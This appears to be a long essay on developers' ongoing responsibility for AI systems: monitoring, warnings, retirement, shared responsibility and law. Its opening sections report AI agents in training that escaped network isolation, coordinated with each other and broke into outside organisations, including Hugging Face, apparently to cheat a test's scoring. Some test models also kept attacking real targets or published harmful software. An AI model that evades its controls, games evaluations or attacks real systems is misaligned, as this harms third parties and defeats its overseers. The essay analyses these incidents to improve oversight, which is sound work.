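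OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, during training, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other and from the internet found ways around both restrictions. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, so the security staff opened an investigation, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service. The leaders in charge of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI then restarted its tests of hacking ability. By 8 July the agents were in contact again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

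Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, so they could cheat.

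OpenAI's choices had made this more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The company had also left out safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure the models' full ability. When it later tested the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

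Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it contacted Hugging Face to have credentials cancelled and learned they had already been cancelled. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

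Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left them connected. One model kept attacking after concluding that its target was real. Another concluded that its environment was simulated and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

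| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into an outside organisation | 11 July (Hugging Face) | From April |
| Company discovers it | 20 July | 23–24 July |
| Company notifies those affected | By 21 July | 27 July |
| Company tells the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies disclosed the break-ins fairly quickly once they knew about them, but took much longer to discover them. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in and 55 days after the agents first gained unintended access to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that some should have prompted an earlier response. The people who had seen the agents communicating weren't the people deciding whether to restart the tests, much as the nurse who notices missed fractures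 isn't the manager who could switch the software off. A duty to monitor therefore has to include passing what employees know to colleagues who can act on it.

The first of Anthropic's three break-ins went unnoticed for about three months. A letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of its monitoring, although the company found all three within two days of starting to look. The episode also shows why developers should warn the public as well as the victims. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have searched its records. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything themselves.

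Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is close to what Goetze recommends. But entanglement isn't needed to explain why Anthropic had to act, because the company also lists ordinary precautions that it and Irregular could have taken, such as checking the internet connections beforehand and watching the tests as they ran. Grodzinsky and her colleagues would call not taking these precautions a failure of diligence.

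### Finding the cause and stopping the work

An investigation that ends too early can lead to the wrong remedy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to *misaligned* strategies, meaning ones their developers didn't want, because the tasks were hard. Closing the network gaps would have solved only the security problem. Anthropic also revised its account. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a later assessment, it wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning that "misalignment of this severity was present".

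Developers also have an interest in how such investigations turn out. OpenAI didn't pay Wijk and his colleagues, and it gave them more than a thousand unredacted records. But it could remove non-public information from their report, and according to Fortune (2026), it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the warning signs in May and OpenAI's handling of the affair, which one would most want an outsider to examine. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and into whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

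Both companies also stopped some of their work. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and Nolan (2026) reports that it also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another incident that had happened by then, in which one of its models took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Better isolation alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the Institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet. When Anthropic resumed testing, it introduced new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's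 *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the July records, the new system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is weak evidence because OpenAI had already used lessons from those records to improve its monitors. An incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the network's settings, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

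OpenAI wrote in its August account that companies must ensure their systems "always remain under meaningful human control". By the conditions set out earlier, its own agents weren't under such control in July. They didn't respond to their developers' reasons, and the staff who could have stopped them didn't know what the agents were doing.

### How the form of release limits what a developer can do

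OpenAI could shut down its agents because they ran on its own computers. After release, a developer's power to act depends on how it chose to distribute the system.

| | Hosted by the developer | Installed by the customer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Sees use directly, within the limits of privacy | Needs records from customers | Relies on its own research and public reports |
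| Warn | Can notify every account holder | Can notify every customer | Can only publish a warning |
| Correct | Can change the system for everyone at once | Can send an update, which customers may not install | Can publish a better version |
| Restrict | Can block a use or a user | Can send a restricted version | Can restrict later versions only |
| Withdraw | Can switch the system off | Can end support and ask customers to stop | Can stop distributing it, but copies remain |

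Grodzinsky and her colleagues hold that open-source developers' lack of control over later users *increases* their ethical responsibility. This seems to conflict with the rule that nobody's responsibility should exceed their ability. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't later switch off the copies, so it can't be at fault for failing to, and publishing the weights may therefore look like a way to owe less.

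The conflict disappears if we separate the time before release from the time after it. A developer about to publish weights still has full control over whether to do so, and that is when it owes the extra care. A rough calculation shows how much. The harm to expect from a possible fault is

expected injuries = probability of the fault × injuries per week × weeks until someone stops it

Suppose a fault would injure one person a week. If the developer hosts the model, notices the fault after four weeks and repairs it in one, five people are hurt. If it publishes the weights instead, and people use the faulty copies for five years, 260 people are hurt. The two releases carry the same expected harm only if the fault is 52 times less likely in the published model.

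The real ratio might be much smaller. Outsiders can study published weights and may find a fault before the developer would have, and some users will repair their own copies. Publication may also do enough good to justify more risk. But a developer should give these reasons before anything is irreversible, so that other people can examine them, and it shouldn't publish if it can't.

A developer can also give up control by handing work to its users. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that when developers decide how much supervision an agent's users must provide, they change how they and those users share responsibility. It warns that some strategies could protect a developer from legal liability and still be morally risky. One example would be giving up the ability to send updates in order to escape liability for later defects.

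Some open-source developers reject these responsibilities. Grodzinsky and her colleagues discuss interviews that Widder and other researchers held with people who build free software for deepfakes (realistic fake videos). Some said that their licence prevented them from controlling what others did with the software, that somebody else would build it if they didn't, or that ethics was up to the user. The licence argument is the weakest, because the developers chose the licence. Somebody else may sometimes build the software anyway, in which case stopping would do little good, but that doesn't excuse developers from making harmful uses harder. Other interviewees were already trying to do so.

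### When a system reaches the end of its life

Retiring a system can hurt people even if the system never had a fault. Second Sight made a retinal implant called the Argus II, which gave some blind people a limited form of vision. A processor turned images from a camera on the user's glasses into signals for electrodes in the eye. Users depended on the implant's maker as people may come to depend on AI, though the implant wasn't an AI system in today's sense. More than 350 people had received one when the company ran short of money, and in 2020 it laid off most of its staff. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that patients had been left without repairs or reliable information. One man whose processor broke had to find a spare himself. Another man's doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan, which can be dangerous with some implants, but couldn't get an answer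 from the company.

The grounds discussed so far only partly explain what was wrong here. Some of the harm came from a risk Second Sight had created, since an unsupported implant can interfere with medical care. But people whose implants stopped working mainly lost a benefit, and nobody normally has to provide a benefit for ever. Second Sight had a further obligation because it had invited these people to rely on it. They had surgery on the understanding that somebody would look after the device, and they couldn't switch to a competitor's.

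How long a developer owes support should therefore depend on how hard it is for people to stop relying on the system. For an implant, that could mean as long as the patient keeps it. A company that may not survive that long has to prepare while it still has money, for example by setting some aside for repairs, storing spare parts, and arranging for another organisation to receive the designs and software if it fails. A company that can't afford any of this should at least tell patients so before the operation.

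In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model it had once made too flattering, with GPT-5 in ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested, some because they had come to think of the old model as a friend, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

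Those people could use another chatbot the next day, so OpenAI didn't owe them anything like lifelong support. Keeping the model wasn't clearly kinder, either. Several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to harm themselves, and the warmth that made people attached to it may have been part of the danger. A developer may have a duty to retire a model that is harming people, even against its users' wishes.

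But fifteen days was short notice for someone who had talked to the model every evening for a year. OpenAI could have announced the date months ahead, reduced the model's worst behavior in the meantime, and told people where to find help if they were struggling. The company knew from the protests in August how attached some users were. Developers should give less notice if a system is dangerous, and more if they encouraged people to depend on it. Hospitals would need even longer notice before losing the X-ray software, because they may have to hire and train people first.

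### Whether this asks too much

The parts of this duty can end at different times, which helps answer the objection that a developer might have to watch over every system it has ever made. That would be absurd for a small firm with a ten-year-old program. The firm can stop improving the program whenever it likes, and it can stop repairing it after fair notice, once people have had a real chance to move to something else. A duty to pass on a serious warning lasts longer, because doing so takes almost no effort. The hard cases are those like the implant, where people can't move to something else. A long duty seems right in those cases because the company knew people would be unable to switch when it sold the product.

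The duty might also deter developers from publishing open models. Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, defends open models as part of the answer to AI's risks, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). His company has an interest in this view, but the July attack is a good example for it. The agents ran on a private company's closed systems, and Hugging Face used open models to help work out what the agents had done.

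The duty would be light for most open software. Grodzinsky and her colleagues distinguish a compiler, a general tool that turns code into a working program, from software that matches DNA samples. The compiler's developers have little responsibility for the programs people make with it, while the developers of the DNA software have much more, because its purpose is specific and its data are sensitive. A volunteer who maintains a small general tool might owe only clear documentation and a warning if she hears of a serious fault. One drawback is that the duty would deter some developers from publishing very capable models that could do great harm, but a developer that can't explain why publication is worth the risk ought to hesitate.

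Monitoring can also turn into surveillance. A company that reads every conversation to look for faults would learn about its users' illnesses, marriages and politics, and might use this information for other purposes. But privacy rules can make faults harder to find, as they did when Anthropic was looking for bugs in its servers in 2025. Often a developer can learn what it needs without knowing whom the information concerns. The X-ray company needs to know whether a patient turned out to have a fracture, but not her name. A chatbot's developer can study conversations that users choose to send in and test the model with invented ones. It should accept that it will miss some faults this way. Privacy is hardly a concern for systems under test, which usually have no customers to spy on, so it did not justify the developers' failure to watch their agents in 2026.

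The last worry is that a developer has to keep the ability to change a system in order to correct it, and can use that same power to raise prices, remove features people like or retire a model they depend on. GPT-4o's users could only complain and hope that OpenAI would listen. Monitoring is also expensive, so strict duties might leave the market to a few rich companies.

Making the duty proportionate to the danger answers part of this, since a firm with five hospitals as customers can telephone them. The rest is harder to answer. The power to withdraw a dangerous version overnight is valuable because it is quick and needs nobody's consent, but a developer doesn't need the same freedom for ordinary changes. It can announce these in advance, give its reasons, and let customers keep the old version for a while if it is safe. When it uses its emergency power, it can explain the decision afterwards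 to somebody who is able to disagree. If a developer stops supporting a system, it has much less reason to prevent others from repairing it. Second Sight's patients would have been better off if someone else had been able to repair their implants.

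## How responsibility is divided as control moves

A developer is rarely the only party that could have prevented or reduced a harm. When the X-ray software misses a fracture, the company that trained it, the manager who bought it, the technicians who connected it to the scanners and the doctor who accepted its finding may all have contributed. They often blame one another, which can make it harder for the patient to hold any of them responsible.

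### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands". He observed that so many government officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to call any of them morally responsible for it. He thought the usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively, didn't work. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the result, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

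*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) uses these tests to reject some common excuses, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had no one else's actions been enough to produce it. He also recommends describing the failure precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused all the environmental damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but much easier to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Even so, he admits that the harm an organisation does can far exceed the sum of its members' individual faults.

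AI makes the problem of many hands worse because the people involved usually work for different organisations. A minister can order two departments to share what they know, but nobody can give that order to both a hospital and its software supplier, and trade secrets may stop them from sharing. People may also contribute years apart, so the engineer who chose the training data may have left before the hospital adjusted the software. Parts that work well separately can also fail together, as OpenAI found when it combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI could at least have tested the combination more thoroughly, but if three companies had made those changes, testing them together might have been nobody's job.

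### Sharing blame and sharing the bill

Suppose three thieves steal a piano that none of them could have lifted alone. Each is guilty of stealing the whole piano, and bringing a fourth thief wouldn't make the others less guilty. But if they drop it and owe the owner €9,000, a fourth thief who pays his part does save the others money, because the total is fixed. Under joint and several liability, a court may let the owner collect the whole sum from any one of them, but she can't collect it twice.

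People who share responsibility needn't be equally to blame. One thief may have planned the burglary while another joined in under threat. Each person's blame depends on what they knew and could do, not on how many people took part. A company that releases dangerous software therefore can't reduce its blame by pointing to a hospital's carelessness, although that carelessness may reduce the damages the company owes.

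Forward-looking duties are different because people can divide them by agreement. Two lifeguards can agree that one will watch the pool and the other the beach. The arrangement is sensible as long as each knows which area is hers and can reach the swimmers there.

### When neither party could have prevented the harm alone

Researchers who study group decisions have a precise definition of responsibility. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, use this one:

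A party is responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the party had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the other parties did.

Dividing control between a developer and a user can leave nobody responsible. Suppose a hospital uses software to screen patients for a dangerous infection, and its laboratory buys new instruments that report a blood value on a different scale. The software will misread the value unless the developer sends a correction and the hospital switches it on.

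| | Hospital is ready to switch it on | Hospital isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sends the correction | Patients are safe | Harm |
| Developer doesn't send it | Harm | Harm |

If the two decide independently, neither can guarantee that patients will be safe, because the other might fail to do its part. So neither is responsible by this definition in any of the three cases of harm. Jiang and Naumov call the set of such cases the responsibility gap. In their example, two factories on a river each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish.

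If each factory has only 10 kilograms, the fish die only if both factories dump their waste. Either could then have saved the fish, so both are responsible. Likewise, if either the developer's tests or the hospital's checks would have caught a software fault, and both parties skipped them, both are responsible. Safeguards that work independently therefore protect patients better than safeguards that work only together, and they make it easier to establish later who failed those patients. Their drawback is what Jiang and Naumov (2025) call diffusion in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. Each party may leave the checking to the other, and then blame the other when it isn't done.

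The gap shrinks if the parties act one after the other and the second can see what the first did. If the correction arrives and the hospital doesn't switch it on, the hospital is responsible because it could have been sure of preventing the harm. Give-way signs work similarly at a junction by establishing which driver has to react to the other. But the order doesn't help if the developer never sends the correction, because the hospital can then do nothing and the developer couldn't have been certain that the hospital would switch it on.

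Jiang and Naumov describe a real procedure with this structure. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, and DNA evidence later shows that the prisoner was innocent. The governor couldn't overrule the board, and the board couldn't have guaranteed that the governor would agree, so by the definition neither is responsible for the execution.

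The board was responsible, as most people would say. The definition requires a way that was *certain* to prevent the harm, which people rarely have. A lifeguard who doesn't throw a rope to a drowning swimmer is still to blame even though the swimmer might have failed to catch it. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival idea, that a party is responsible if its own action guaranteed the bad outcome. The board's refusal and the developer's failure to send the correction each did that. Thompson's test for causes gives the same answer. People can therefore be to blame in the two-party gap even though nobody had complete control.

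### Higher-order responsibility

Jiang and Naumov keep the strict definition and add *second-order* responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. If the developer had sent the correction, either there would have been no harm or the hospital would have been responsible for it. The developer therefore had a sure way to prevent harm for which nobody was responsible, so it is second-order responsible.

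They illustrate this with a conference submission that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair didn't assign it, the chair is second-order responsible. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap, and one can ask who should have appointed one.

This search eventually ends. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* parties each act once, in a fixed order, and could somehow have avoided the harm, no gap remains at the *n*th order. The last party to act is responsible in every case where it still had a safe choice. Whether any other case belongs to the gap depends only on what the earlier parties did, so the same reasoning applies to the second-to-last party, and so on back to the first.

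The idea is useful for finding people who should have made somebody responsible, such as a hospital director who never appointed anyone to read the developer's warnings. It is less convincing as an account of what the developer did wrong, because the developer's main failing was leaving patients in danger, not leaving them without a hospital to blame. The model also assumes that each party acts only once and sees what happened before, but a developer may send dozens of updates that the hospital never hears about. The theorem may be hard to use in a large supply chain, because computer scientists know no efficient method for checking whether a given order of responsibility closes the gap.

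### A claimed impossibility theorem

In a preprint, *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to have proved that when people and sufficiently autonomous AI agents influence each other in a loop, there is no legitimate way to assign responsibility to individuals. They say better audits or more transparency wouldn't help unless they made the agents less autonomous.

They set four conditions for assigning responsibility. Only those who helped cause an outcome can have a share. No share can exceed the probability with which its bearer could foresee the outcome. At least one share must be substantial, and the shares must add up to 1.

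Their measure of an agent's autonomy, *a*, runs from 0 to 1. It combines how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve with how much of what it believes the supervisor can't infer. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*, where *a* belongs to the least autonomous agent in the loop. If the loop has *k* members, their shares add up to at most

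*k* × (1 − *a*)

This is less than 1 whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*. With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, the shares can't add up to more than 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conditions are hard to accept. Blame, unlike compensation, doesn't have to be divided into shares that add up to a fixed total, as the example of the thieves shows. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support, but that rule makes each defendant liable for the whole harm.

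The second condition, which limits responsibility by foresight, causes more trouble. Suppose a drunk driver, alone in an ordinary car, has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. That condition caps his share of responsibility at 0.001. Nobody else contributed, so the shares can't add up to 1. The conditions therefore rule out assigning responsibility even for a drunk-driving death with no AI involved. To be responsible for the death, a driver needs to know that he is taking a serious risk, but he doesn't need to know that he will probably kill someone.

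A step in the proof also looks wrong. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that because the agent's reasoning is hard to know, an outcome is hard to foresee. But anyone who knows that an outcome occurs 95 per cent of the time can predict it with 95 per cent confidence without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning.

The theorem also applies only to outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, in a fixed network of people and agents. It leaves out the developer who trained the agent and the manager who deployed it, unless they are in the loop themselves. Yet a developer who updates the agent changes how it behaves.

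Even by its own threshold of 0.67, the theorem covers few of the examples in the preprint. A hospital with three AI systems scores 0.175, and a trading firm scores 0.621. The firm passes the threshold only when Tibebu and Shemtaga raise its agents' autonomy. They tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but acknowledge that this checks only the model's consistency. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to a group.

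Their practical advice is better than the theorem. They suggest that AI agents shouldn't adapt to human reviewers' responses while the reviewers are still deciding. Such feedback loops make it harder for anyone to predict what will happen next.

### A screening tool from purchase to retirement

A simple way to divide responsibility is by profession. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate AI that calls it benign. The AI is wrong, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues want developers to anticipate and correct such errors, and the hospital and its staff to explain the tool to patients and answer for harm. They don't think any of these people is strictly to blame, but they think all of them should accept some responsibility because they chose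 to make or use a system that nobody can fully explain.

This is a reasonable starting point, but the hospital may be the only party able to anticipate an error caused by its own new instruments. Ulgen's *A ‘Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach’ to Legal Responsibility for AI* proposes looking at each stage of a system's life. At every stage, responsibility can fall on designers, programmers, manufacturers, operators or owners, and it covers future obligations as well as past conduct.

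The infection-screening tool shows how this might work. Over several years, five things happen to it.

| Event | Who knew | Who could act | Who had authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchase** | The developer knew that the tool often misses infections in patients taking steroids; the hospital knew how many such patients it had | The developer could warn the hospital; the hospital could test the tool first | The developer over the sale, the hospital over the purchase |
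| **Local tuning** | The hospital's data team knew what it had changed; the developer knew how the original model reacts to such changes | The data team | The hospital, within the limits of its licence |
| **Silent update** | Only the developer | The developer | The developer |
| **Drift** | Nurses noticed more false alarms; a manager knew that the hospital had begun screening everyone; the developer knew what that does to alarms | The hospital could narrow the screening; the developer could adjust the tool | The manager over screening, the developer over the software |
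| **Retirement** | The developer knew the remaining faults; the hospital knew which wards still used the tool | The developer could extend support; the hospital could stop using the tool | Each over its own decision |

When the hospital bought the tool, the developer had a duty to warn it clearly about patients on steroids, and the hospital had a duty to its patients to test the tool on old records before relying on it. If the developer gave the warning and the hospital still used the tool on those patients, the hospital is mainly responsible for the missed infections. If the developer hid the result, most of the responsibility stays with the developer.

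The hospital's data team then trained the infection-detection tool further on the hospital's own patients, which reduced false alarms but made it miss more infections in the elderly. The hospital had a duty to those patients to test the new version on different age groups. The developer had to tell the hospital what could go wrong with further training, and was still responsible for dealing with faults that the training hadn't affected. In some cases, EU law would treat the hospital as the new provider.

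One night the developer replaced the underlying model without telling anyone, and the hospital's adjustments didn't suit the new one. The developer owed its customers notice, a test with their settings and a way to restore the old version. The nurse who trusted the tool the next morning did nothing wrong. But if the hospital had agreed to check the tool every month and didn't, it shares responsibility for the harm that continued after the first missed check, which would have revealed the problem.

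When the hospital began screening everyone it admitted, the share of correct alarms fell from half to less than a sixth, as in the earlier calculation. Nobody had all the relevant information. The nurses should have reported this to the manager, the manager should have asked the developer before changing the policy, and the developer should have explained in advance that alarms become less reliable when fewer patients are infected.

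When the developer ended support, it owed the hospital a list of known faults and enough notice to find a replacement. The hospital had to set a date for switching the tool off. If it had the list and kept using the tool after that date, the hospital was responsible for that decision and most of its consequences.

### The handover rule

These cases have the same pattern. A party that knew about a danger and could act on it owed action. A party that knew but couldn't act, like the nurses, owed a warning to somebody who could. A party that could act but didn't know, like the manager, owed an effort to find out. This is what one would expect if responsibility requires both knowledge and control, and it suggests a general rule:

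*Responsibility for preventing a harm follows knowledge of the danger and the power to act on it. A handover transfers that responsibility only if both of them pass to the new party.*

Power here includes both ability and authority. A technician who knows how to switch off the tool but would lose her job for doing so has little power over it.

The rule explains why Matthias was wrong to think that an operating manual is enough to transfer control. A hospital can learn from a manual that the tool performs poorly on certain patients, but it still can't retrain the model. A contract that makes the customer responsible for all results may give the customer neither knowledge of the tool's faults nor the power to repair them, even if it changes who pays for harm. If the developer shares its knowledge of a fault but keeps the power to repair it, the hospital takes on some responsibility and the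 developer keeps its own.

If the tool was trained carelessly, the developer remains to blame for that even after the hospital has taken over everything else.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 led to a court case that tests how responsibility is divided. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. Ta Nea's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

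In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver, McGee, 67 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million and divided it in those proportions, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, as ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports, so the company owes about $243 million.

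*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the victims' side as saying that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that the driver, McGee, had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash. Their lawyer has said that Tesla designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but chose not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. Tesla blames McGee alone and has said that he overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator.

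McGee was clearly responsible under the handover rule, because he knew he wasn't watching the road and could have left the phone where it was. Tesla shared responsibility if it gave him a false idea of what Autopilot could do, because it then handed him the job of supervising the car without the knowledge he needed. Tesla also kept the power to limit where Autopilot would work. On the victims' account, then, both were responsible, as the jury found. If Tesla's account is right, McGee had all the knowledge and power he needed, and he bears nearly all the responsibility under the rule.

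The rule can't produce the 33 per cent figure, and the verdict is only weak evidence for the rule because the jury was applying Florida law. But the two sides are arguing about the facts that matter under the rule. The result is also very different from that of the criminal case after the death in Tempe, where the operator alone faced charges and became something like a moral crumple zone.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensation, but far more than the jury awarded if based on the whole $129 million.

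Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the verdict against Tesla could hold back innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A manufacturers' association objected that it would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). That objection is fair if a carmaker could do nothing about the recklessness, but less fair if its product made drivers less careful and it could have changed the product. On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to cancel the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

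### Choosing not to know

If responsibility follows knowledge, a company might try to avoid responsibility by learning as little as possible. A developer that never asked hospitals for their results would know of no faults to warn them about, while a more careful competitor would keep taking on new duties as it found faults.

But the rule has to include what a party ought to know. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive is responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because she was paying people to finish quickly. Similarly, a developer that sends updates without notice can't predict which hospital will have trouble, but it should expect that some will.

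The philosopher Holly Smith called an action that culpably worsens one's own knowledge a "benighting act". Lang and colleagues apply the idea to medical AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. In their view, a hospital is culpably ignorant of something whether it adopts such a tool and knows less about the basis of its diagnoses, or refuses it and accepts more human error. That seems too harsh on a hospital that picks the more accurate tool for good reasons. But the hospital has all the more reason to measure how often the tool is right if it can't inspect the tool's reasoning.

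What a party should find out depends on how serious the harm could be and how easily the party could discover the danger. A hospital can't be expected to analyse the developer's model, but it can compare a month of alarms with laboratory results. If courts and customers judge companies by what such checks would have shown, a company gains nothing by skipping them. A company has less reason to check when nobody outside it can tell what a check would have revealed.

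### Whether everyone's job becomes nobody's

The other, practical worry is that if the developer, the data team, the manager and the nurses share responsibility, each may assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Thompson found this in large organisations, where the people who knew about a defect often lacked the power to fix it, and those who could fix it often didn't know about it, though they usually should have.

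He proposes appointing particular people to watch how an organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, when necessary. If they neglect this, everyone knows whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the disaster. For the screening tool, the hospital could name one person who receives every notice from the developer and can suspend the tool. The developer could name one person who receives every report from hospitals and can withdraw an update. Second-order responsibility also gives directors a reason to make such appointments, since a director who appoints nobody has to answer for the result.

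Vague investigations can undo such arrangements. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deciding not to blame individuals. The commission's report contains phrases such as "information was not shared", which leave out who should have shared it and whose job needs to change. Investigators of the screening tool should be able to name who approved the silent update and who should have told the hospital.

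Thompson concedes that his solution adds to the number of people involved. His overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which can conflict because people learn most about an organisation from colleagues they may then be reluctant to criticise. An overseer without the power to stop anything would just be a convenient person to blame. A hospital can't appoint someone with authority over its supplier, so the two have to agree on who will do what before something goes wrong. A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get a large developer to agree.

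## Legal duties over a system's lifespan

A small hospital may be unable to make a large developer promise to test its updates or report faults, but a law can impose those duties on every developer. Product liability makes developers pay for harm after it happens, while safety regulation requires them to take precautions beforehand.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers self-driving vehicles, and California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful AI models.

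| | EU AI Act | US medical devices | UK self-driving vehicles | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must watch | Developer and deployer | Mainly the manufacturer | The company behind the vehicle, and the government | The developer |
| Who may change the system | Anyone, but a large unplanned change needs a new assessment | The manufacturer, within an approved plan or with new permission | The company, if the vehicle still meets the legal test | The developer |
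| Who must be told of serious trouble | Authorities, and often deployers | The FDA | The government | A state office |
| Who can stop it | Developer, deployer or authorities | The manufacturer, or the FDA in serious cases | The company or the government | Mainly the developer |
| Main gap | Small changes that add up | Slow loss of accuracy | Cars that only assist the driver | Incidents without a catastrophe or injury |

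### Duties while a system is in use

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. The hiring tool is high-risk because of what employers use it for. The X-ray software is high-risk if it is a medical device that already needs an outside inspection under EU law. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of this category, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, which summarises draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

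The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life and revise its risk assessment when new ones emerge. The system must record events automatically, and developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for an applicant who learns of possible discrimination a year later.

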